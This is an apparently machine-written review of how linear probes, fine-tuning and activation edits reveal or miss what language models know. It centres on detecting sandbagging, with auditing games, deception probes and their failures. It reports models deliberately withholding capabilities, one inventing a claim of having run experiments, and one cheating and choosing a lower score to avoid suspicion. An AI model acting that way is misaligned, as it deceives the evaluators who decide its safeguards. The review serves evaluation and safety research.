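In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the transformer's input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe on the trained vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a model without an accurate map of space can't work out distances, and so can't work out gravity.

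That can't be the whole explanation, because a model with such small errors must represent positions precisely somewhere. Liu and colleagues probed only the vectors at the input, and they accept that the map might exist in a nonlinear form.

Their second explanation is more convincing. They trained transformers on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions the model could see. These are the R² values of linear probes at the best layer:

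| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given a long stretch of an orbit can fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve, as Kepler did, without calculating any force. Its predictions were also more accurate than those of the model given two positions. Vafa and colleagues' transformer was given long sequences, so it may have learned a correct description of orbits that differs from the one they tested for.

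The result for two positions is weaker evidence that a network discovered Newton's law. For a planet of unit mass and a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + force × Δt².

The force is therefore almost a linear function of the two positions the model receives and the one it outputs, so a linear probe should find the force in any model that does this task well. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so their two-position model might still fail the fine-tuning test.

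### Othello boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the coin-toss version on five kinds of network trained on Othello games. For comparison, they fine-tuned untrained copies in the same way:

| Network | R, untrained | R, trained on games | D, untrained | D, trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
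| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The trained transformer almost always chose legal moves, but it did no better than the untrained one on these scores. Some of the high D values probably just reflect erratic answers. The untrained recurrent network, for example, scored close to what random answers would score.

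The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's R was 0.862 and its D was 0.363. With 500 examples, R was 0.578 and D was 0.853. The inputs were also narrow, since they all came from reorderings of one ten-move opening position, so that a model couldn't score well just by checking whether two games contained the same moves.

Training on games looks much more useful when the new task is a natural question about the board. These are the transformer's accuracies after fine-tuning:

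| Question | Untrained | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|
| Does black or white have more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

All five kinds of network improved on all three questions, so something they learned from predicting moves carries over to questions about the board.

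Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these questions, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.96 for accuracy. But they use R/(1 − D) as the summary score and give the correlations without signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, but they are negative, so networks with higher summary scores did worse. The untrained recurrent network has by far the highest summary score, because its D is nearly 1, and it did worst on two of the three questions. R alone correlates positively with accuracy, between 0.53 and 0.77.

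The researchers also found that the models gave more similar answers for different boards when those boards had the same legal moves. For the trained transformer, D was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the models often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

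This makes sense, since the training objective only required legal moves. But boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, and the comparison doesn't control for that, so the models may partly be treating similar boards alike.

### Why fine-tuning can miss a board that a probe can read

These results don't contradict Nanda and colleagues' finding that a linear probe can read nearly every square of the board. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, 10m and s, where m and s are each +1 or −1, m depends on the legal moves, and s depends on one disc. In a small fine-tuning set, m and s both happen to equal the label y in every example.

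If a linear output step starts with zero weights, each example changes them in proportion to y × (10m, s), which is always (10, 1). The score for a new input is then proportional to 10 × 10m + 1 × s = 100m + s, so m determines the answer whenever m and s disagree. A probe trained on thousands of positions in which m and s vary separately would still read s perfectly.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed the same explanation for why language models rely on crude shortcuts after fine-tuning even when their activations contain rich grammatical information. They argue that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it.

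Whether knowledge carries over can also depend on how training changes the network's weights. In Park's experiments, a probe could clearly read a world map from the network, but fine-tuning on distances failed to add invented cities to that map. Park concludes that a network can be neatly organised when it computes answers but not when training changes its weights. When Park trained separate models on the tasks, some tasks produced more similar representations than others. Fine-tuning carried over better between those tasks, even in the model trained on all seven.

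Fine-tuning therefore tests both what the model represents and what further training can easily use. A model that fails may still represent the board, but someone who adapts it with a few examples can't count on it to use the board.

### Training on the state of a Rubik's cube

If a better representation of the state helps with later learning, improving it on purpose should improve later performance. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, tested this with the 2×2×2 Rubik's cube. The cube has 24 coloured squares and about 3.67 million possible states, none more than 11 moves from the solution.

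They trained small transformers in three ways. The first group was given a scrambled cube and learned to predict the moves of a shortest solution. The second group first learned to predict the colour of every square after each of a series of random moves, and then learned the first group's task. The third group learned both tasks together.

Linear probes read the cube's state more accurately in the second and third groups. The researchers also replaced the represented state with that of another cube, which was equally far from the solution but shared no good next move with the original. Models in these two groups more often switched to a good move for the new cube, so they seem to have relied more on the represented state.

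The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An attempt earned a reward only if it solved the cube. The models that had learned to predict the state improved more than the others, especially on cubes far from the solution. The second group did best.

The second group also had an extra data set of random moves, which might explain part of its lead. The third group is a fairer comparison because it used the same cubes as the first, with extra labels, and it also did better than the first. This is good evidence that training on the state helps later learning, at least for one small model and one puzzle. It is weaker evidence that an experimenter could use probe accuracy to predict the gains, since training on the state may have improved other things.

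### Rewards by coin toss

Any test that trains on correct answers raises the worry that the training supplied the ability. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, remove that information by rewarding answers at random. For each question, the model writes several answers and a coin toss decides whether each one earns a reward. Training then compares each reward with the group's average. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1, which make the first and third answers more likely whether or not they are correct. In symbols,

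I(R; C | H, X) = 0,

where R is the reward, C is whether the answer is correct, X is the question and H is the training so far. The reward carries no information about correctness.

Mao and colleagues use this to study *reachability*, the best average performance that a model can attain from its current state with a given kind and amount of training. They tested copies of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different stages of its training, on newly generated arithmetic problems. The average changes in accuracy were:

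- Early in pretraining, correct rewards added 0.4 percentage points and random rewards 0.5.
- At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points to a starting accuracy of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3.
- Shortly into the next phase, which used more carefully chosen data, random rewards added 26.8 points to a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

The model's score before training predicted these gains poorly. Two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

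Random rewards can help because the question still indicates the type of task, and the rewards may by chance reinforce a useful habit the model already has. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They acknowledge that the model may simply be learning to produce its answers more reliably.

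The method is too unstable to use for measurement yet. Across 12 copies from the later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The averages are safer figures than the best run, because picking the best run requires scoring the runs against the correct answers. A small gain from random rewards also doesn't mean that the model has little capability to bring out. At the end of pretraining, random rewards revealed only 4.3 of the 79.5 points that correct rewards could.

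### When probe accuracy forecasts the result

In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022), Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz made the most direct attempt to forecast fine-tuning results from probes. They took five language models and made damaged copies of four of them by training on scrambled text, which gave 25 models in total. They probed all 12 layers of each model for seven grammatical and semantic properties, then used the probes' accuracies to predict how well the model would do after fine-tuning on six language tasks.

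With the best three probe scores for each task, the prediction error was 42% to 81% lower than with random numbers. This comparison overstates the probes' advantage, because the researchers chose the best of 95,284 possible combinations of scores but did not select the random numbers in the same way. Using the scores from all 12 layers for a single property avoids this selection, and still reduced the error by 38% to 43% on average. But the predictions mostly failed for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where five of the seven properties reduced the error by less than 7% and one increased it.

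Most of the 25 models were damaged versions of others, so the probes may partly have measured the damage. That would still be useful to a developer choosing between copies of a model, especially since probing took about two hours of computing and fine-tuning took about thirty. But the results are weaker evidence about whether probes can rank undamaged models.

Predicting whether a model will use a feature after further training also requires looking at the other features it could use instead. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively if a target feature was present, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and negatively if it wasn't. A misleading feature, such as the word "review", always accompanied the target during training. On test prompts with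 only one of the two features, the model earned more reward the easier the target was to extract relative to the misleading feature, as measured by a probe's description length.

The model could learn to use a target feature that was hard to extract if the training data had enough counterexamples, in which the misleading feature appeared without the target. On three tasks with increasingly difficult targets, the model learned to ignore the misleading feature once counterexamples made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training examples, respectively.

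Probe accuracy therefore predicts fine-tuning performance reasonably well only when the new task depends on the probed property in a simple way, the task needs no abilities that the probe doesn't measure, and no easier feature fits the fine-tuning examples equally well. An experimenter can check for an easier feature by probing for the likely candidates too and comparing description lengths. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because two features can both have near-perfect probe accuracy while one is much easier to learn from a few examples.

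## What probes add to capability evaluations

Developers use capability evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. If the tests underestimate what the model can do, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. A probe may be a useful check because it doesn't depend on the model's answers, though how useful depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

### Four claims about a model's ability

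The easiest claim to support is that a model can do at least a certain task, because the evaluator only has to get the model to do it reliably. A probe can suggest which tasks to try harder on if it picks out right answers to new questions better than a classifier that receives only the text. The probe can't establish the claim alone, because the right answers come from the model and the probe together, and the likely error is to credit the model with what the probe computed. The evaluator still has to get the answers from the model itself. That might take better prompts, a little further training, or an edit to the activations that is the same for every question and so can't supply the answers.

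Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can. The probe would have to fail at every layer, while the same kind of probe succeeded on a model known to have the ability. Even then, the evaluator's likely mistake is to conclude that the model lacks an ability it has. The probe may fail only because the evaluator described the property in the wrong way, as happened with the black-and-white labels for Othello discs. A model may also lack the answer when it finishes reading a question, then work it out over several pages of reasoning or look it up. Serious attempts to elicit the ability therefore have to fail as well.

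A gap between a model's activations and its answers isn't enough to show that the model is withholding a capability, because a misplaced cut-off can produce the same gap. A probe for withholding has to score high on models that withhold and low on honest models that are weak, unusual or recently fine-tuned. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that probes flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models, so they were detecting fine-tuning rather than withholding. The evaluator also needs independent evidence, such as a large rise in the model's score when the suspected cause of withholding is removed. False accusations are the more likely error if the probe was trained by comparing an altered model with its original, while missed cases are more likely if the model withholds in a way that the probe's training examples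 didn't include.

The last claim is that a model will soon be able to do something. To support it, a probe's score would have to rise a predictable interval before the ability appears, in models that the evaluator didn't use to estimate that interval. The evaluator also needs a record of failed forecasts, because the likely error is to predict an ability that arrives much later or not at all. Suppose a probe's score rose before all ten abilities that a developer's models have gained so far, but also rose for 30 tasks that the models still can't do. Then only a quarter of the rises were followed by the ability. In Billa's experiments, the probability of the right answer also rose long before accuracy did, so the evaluator should check whether that simpler signal forecasts equally well.

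### One right step and a finished task

The abilities that worry evaluators most usually take many steps, such as breaking into a computer network. A probe normally tests one step at a time. Suppose it can read the right next step from a model's activations 95% of the time, and the task has 40 steps. If each error is independent and ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is

0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13.

Models can often recover from mistakes. If the model repairs half of its errors, its chance of success per step rises to 0.975 and its chance of finishing rises to 0.36. The chance of finishing therefore depends heavily on the model's ability to correct its errors, which the probe didn't measure.

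The 95% may itself be too optimistic. To label the right next step, an experimenter usually probes the model at each point in records of successful attempts. In a real attempt, the model has to continue from situations created by its own mistakes, which those records don't contain. It also has to turn the information into an action, such as a working command, whereas the probe only has to choose among labels.

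Low accuracy on single steps doesn't rule out success on the whole task, because a model can try several approaches and test which one works. Evaluators therefore need to run the whole task. Afterwards, a probe may help indicate where the model lacked the information and where it had the information but acted wrongly.

### Labels and access

A probe can only find what someone has labelled, so an evaluator must decide in advance which property to look for and can't use a probe to find an ability nobody has thought of. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this limit when it monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It began with a list of concepts, including deception and unsafe behaviour, and looked for matching features in the model's activations. It then added others it had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

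The labels also have to be correct. Othello boards are easy to label, but questions in advanced biology or hacking take experts, and even they can't label questions whose answers no expert knows. Labelling whether a model is withholding a capability is harder still. To train a probe on honest and dishonest behaviour, the evaluator needs examples in which the model is certainly honest, and a model suspected of withholding may not provide any.

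*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in choosing a probe's examples of a model that isn't withholding its capabilities. An evaluator can collect them from harmless conversations, where the model has little reason to withhold anything. But those conversations differ from the dangerous-capability tests, so the probe may respond to the change of subject. Examples closer to the tests reduce that problem but are more likely to include withholding.

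Finally, an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a model can't probe it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes the same limit for two proposed ways of detecting sandbagging. One adds random noise to the model's weights, which requires access to them, and the other uses linear probes, which require access to the model's internals.

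### A worked evaluation

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator gives a model 400 four-option questions about laboratory methods. A linear probe, trained on other questions with their answers, scores each option from the model's activations and chooses the highest. A text-only classifier does the same from the words of the question and the option, without using the model. The results are:

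| Method | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Model's own answers | 27% |
| Probe | 68% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 26% |
| Text-only classifier | 55% |

With 400 questions, the standard error for a guesser is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 2.2 percentage points,

so neither 27% nor 26% differs clearly from guessing. The shuffled-label result is reassuring about one thing, that the test answers haven't leaked into the probe's training. It says little about memorising, because all the test questions are new.

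The probe's 41-point lead over the model should not all be counted as hidden knowledge. The probe is 43 points above guessing and the text-only classifier is 30 points above guessing, so about 70% of the probe's gain over guessing is available without the model. Perhaps the classifier does well because the right option is often the longest, in which case the questions need rewriting.

That leaves 13 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

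√(0.68 × 0.32 / 400 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 3.4 points,

so luck is an unlikely explanation. The activations do seem to contain something that this classifier couldn't extract from the text. A stronger classifier, or a probe on another model's activations, might still close the gap. The evaluator can now sort the possible statements:

| Statement | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With this prompt, the model did no better than guessing | Yes | 27% is within one standard error of 25% |
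| A trained probe chose the right option 68% of the time | Yes | Readers also need the classifier's 55% |
| The activations added 13 points over the text-only classifier | Yes | The figure applies only to this classifier |
| The model can answer 68% of these questions | No | The model answered 27% |
| The model lacks this knowledge | No | The evaluator tried only one prompt |
| The model is holding back | No | A formatting problem could have the same effect |
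| The model will soon pass the test | No | One version of a model provides no trend |

The next checks take little effort. The evaluator should look at how often the model chose each letter, because a model that always answers "A" will score 27% if "A" is right 27% of the time. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to the four options may reveal much of what the probe found. The evaluator can then put worked examples in the prompt or fine-tune a copy of the model on a few questions.

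Suppose fine-tuning on 20 questions raises the model's score to 64%. The evaluator could then report that the model can answer 64% of such questions after that amount of training. But fine-tuning might have taught the model to choose the longest option, so the evaluator would need to check the result on rewritten questions.

A score far below 25% would be more suspicious than 27%, because a model needs some information about the right answers to avoid them so consistently. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), one model got 4% of school science questions right when it was withholding its ability and 85% when it was not. Evaluators don't need a probe to see that something is wrong with a score of 4%. A model that withholds by scoring close to chance, or as well as a weaker model would, is much harder to recognise.

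### An audit of models with hidden abilities

Evaluators rarely know whether a real model is withholding abilities, so they can't tell how often their methods are right. To test their methods, researchers build models with a known hidden ability that they can switch back on. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, used such models in an auditing game. One team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, withheld abilities. The other three did not, but they had odd habits or other features that might look suspicious. A second team had to identify the withholding models without knowing how the first team had prepared them.

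In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second, they had another 80 and could also train the models. These are the probabilities that they gave for each model withholding something:

| Model | Withholding? | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
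| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

To win, the auditors had to assign at least a 90% probability of withholding ability to the models that were doing so, and no more than 50% to the others. They got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. The winning rules may have led them to exaggerate their probabilities. Still, after the first phase they wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was withholding ability on many tasks.

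Even the auditors' one success was partly luck. Oak withheld its ability only on a set of hacking challenges. The auditors gave a 75% probability that it was doing so there, but a 92% probability that it was doing so on a set of reasoning tasks, where it was not withholding anything.

The deception probes did better than the auditors did. The auditors had trained the probes on activations from models told to pretend to be honest or dishonest while making true or false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tasks, more consistently than any other model's. But the auditors didn't trust the scores enough to rely on them. The probes also responded to double negatives and repeated answer options, which Baobab and Oak both tended to produce, and nobody found a way to correct for this.

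In one check that worked well, the auditors told each model to underperform and looked at whether its deception score rose as its accuracy fell. Oak's score didn't rise, so they disregarded its probe. This prevented a misleading result but left them with no useful probe evidence about Oak.

Once the researchers knew which models were which, they could make comparisons that the auditors couldn't. Cedar's deception scores were higher when it was withholding its ability than when the researchers switched the ability back on, even after they controlled for whether its answers were right. Maple had looked suspicious because the auditors had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations. Its scores were no longer elevated when the researchers used a larger and more varied set.

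The same analysis also showed the probes' limits. On noughts and crosses, they mostly indicated more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered. The researchers also trained new probes for sandbagging, using transcripts from a weaker model that they trusted. The new probes flagged Cedar on the hacking challenges and noughts and crosses, but not on the reasoning tasks, and they couldn't identify Oak. Because the researchers knew the right answers when they ran these tests, the results don't show that the auditors would have won with the new probes.

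Further training was more useful than any probe. In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much each improved. Cedar improved most on the tasks where it had held back most. The auditors didn't have time to train Yew or to try the method on Oak for the hacking challenges, where later tests showed it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

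That figure overstates what Oak had hidden, since switching its ability back on added only 13 points. Some honest models improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the example. A large gain after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding its ability, but it does show what the model can do after that training, which may be all a developer needs to know when choosing safeguards.

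Both withholding models came from the same original model, and only one team did the auditing, so the game can't provide reliable error rates. Its models might also be easier to unlock than a model that chose by itself to underperform and resisted attempts to change it.

### Restoring an ability by editing activations

An edit can provide stronger evidence of ability than a probe, because the answer has to come from the model. Le and colleagues took the average activations when a model was answering honestly, subtracted the average when it was withholding, and scaled the result to a direction v of length 1. For a new question, they replaced the activations h with

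h′ = h − (h·v)v + t*v,

where t* is the average value along v when the model is honest. This is like the swap described earlier, but it uses an average instead of the value for one other input. Since t* is the same for every question, it contains no information about which answer is right.

They made this edit at five layers and measured the share of the hidden ability that it restored:

(accuracy after the edit − accuracy while withholding) / (honest accuracy − accuracy while withholding).

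The table gives results for four of the eleven models in the main comparison. Values above 100% mean that the model did slightly better than in its honest state:

| Model | Edit to the honest value | Edit to zero | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 34% | 102% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 68% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 101% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 6% | 100% |

Random directions restored almost nothing. When setting the value along v to zero failed, it was because this did not move the value far enough. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the value was about −28 when the model was withholding and 68 when it was honest. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to around 31, and then rose sharply. An evaluator who only tried setting the value to zero could have wrongly concluded that the direction had little to do with the withheld ability.

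The same direction can serve as a detector, with h·v as the score. Le and colleagues fitted it on school science questions and applied it to questions about hazardous biology and hacking, where it distinguished answers that withheld something from honest ones with an AUROC of about 1.0. The direction seems to represent withholding itself, regardless of what is withheld.

But the detector failed when the withholding had a different origin. Some models withheld because the prompt instructed them to, and others because they had been trained to. A direction fitted on one kind had an average AUROC of 0.42 on the other, and individual runs ranged from 0 to 1. Reversing the detector wouldn't fix this, since it would spoil the runs that had worked. So even if a detector has passed tests on many subjects, an evaluator can't count on it unless the suspect model withholds in the same way as the models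 used to build it.

The edit also depends on knowing what the model's activations look like when it is honest. As few as two pairs of honest and withholding examples restored almost all of the ability, but Le and colleagues obtained the honest examples by switching the ability on. When they did not switch it on, they restored only about 28% of the ability to answer questions on hazardous subjects. They consider finding a trustworthy honest example the main unsolved problem for real models.

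Le and colleagues say that ordinary testing gives a lower bound on a model's ability, and that editing its weights or activations gives something closer to an upper bound. But their results show that edits can also underestimate ability. In a type of model built to resist elicitation, neither the edit nor fine-tuning restored more than 19% of the hidden ability. When they switched the ability on, accuracy came within four points of the original model's, which shows that the ability was still there.

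In a similar model from another research group, the result depended heavily on the scoring method. Le and colleagues seemed to have restored 89% of the ability when they looked only at which answer letter the edited model preferred, but the share fell to 35% when they let it write freely, and much of the text was incoherent. A probe that chooses among four options could overstate a model's practical ability for the same reason.

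Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, edited a different part of the network. They measured which attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, tend to vary together. They then switched off the heads whose links to their usual group weakened most when the model was withholding. In a second version, they trained a small adjustment to those heads on correct answers. These are the accuracies for two versions of Mistral with abilities hidden by training:

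| Method | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Five examples, with heads switched off | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Trained adjustment to the heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |

Niyigaba and colleagues' trained adjustment recovered much more than fine-tuning did, but putting five examples in the prompt worked about as well and required no access to the model's internals. Switching off selected heads was more useful for models instructed to answer wrongly. On a broad set of exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B scored 20.0% with five examples and 47.1% when the selected heads were also switched off.

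Fine-tuning did much worse on the two Mistral models than in the other two studies. Niyigaba and colleagues took their training examples from general exam questions, which may not have matched the subject in which the models were withholding their ability. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues found that training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on the hacking challenges. Results can also vary a lot between fine-tuning runs. On the exam questions, Qwen3-32B averaged 63.6% after full fine-tuning, give or take 19 points across five runs. One failed attempt at fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

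### What laboratories and institutes have done

Developers publish evaluation results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic based these judgements on automated tests and trials with people.

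Anthropic had another model grade 500 transcripts from the biology and chemistry tests and 300 from the hacking tests for signs of sandbagging. None scored above 1 out of 10. This is some evidence against clumsy or openly discussed underperformance, but much weaker evidence against sandbagging by a model like Cedar, in whose transcripts Taylor and colleagues' auditors found nothing suspicious.

Anthropic did examine the model's activations, but for a different purpose. It used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, mainly on transcripts that its monitoring had flagged from an early version of the model. In one case, the model claimed that a new strategy for a computer game had won "in my runs", although it couldn't run the game. The tool's descriptions of the activations at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Such descriptions help distinguish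 a fabrication from an honest mistake, but they don't measure how well the model can program.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Anthropic used features of the activations to pick out unusual transcripts during training. But to check for sandbagging in the capability tests, it had a model grade 1,000 transcripts and people review the 20 most suspicious. One contained possible sandbagging. The tested model had found several ways to cheat on a task and chose one with a worse score because a perfect score might look suspicious.

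In these two system cards, no capability threshold rested on a probe.

The UK AI Security Institute has come closer to using probes in evaluations, although it aimed to detect underperformance rather than measure ability. In its early experiments, deception probes worked extremely well on two open Llama models that researchers had told to underperform. *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging*, published in July 2025, reports later results that qualified this success, and also covers work on frontier models and data from real testing. After the auditing game, the Institute concluded that probes were useful for identifying sandbagging but could be fragile and easily confused.

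The Institute also pointed out that outside testers don't always have permission to train a model, which rules out the method that worked best in the game. Developers can train their own models but may not do so for their tests. Anthropic had limited confidence in its tests of whether Mythos Preview could evade monitoring, partly because it hadn't fine-tuned the model for those specific tasks. It also acknowledged that the model might have been sandbagging on the tests.
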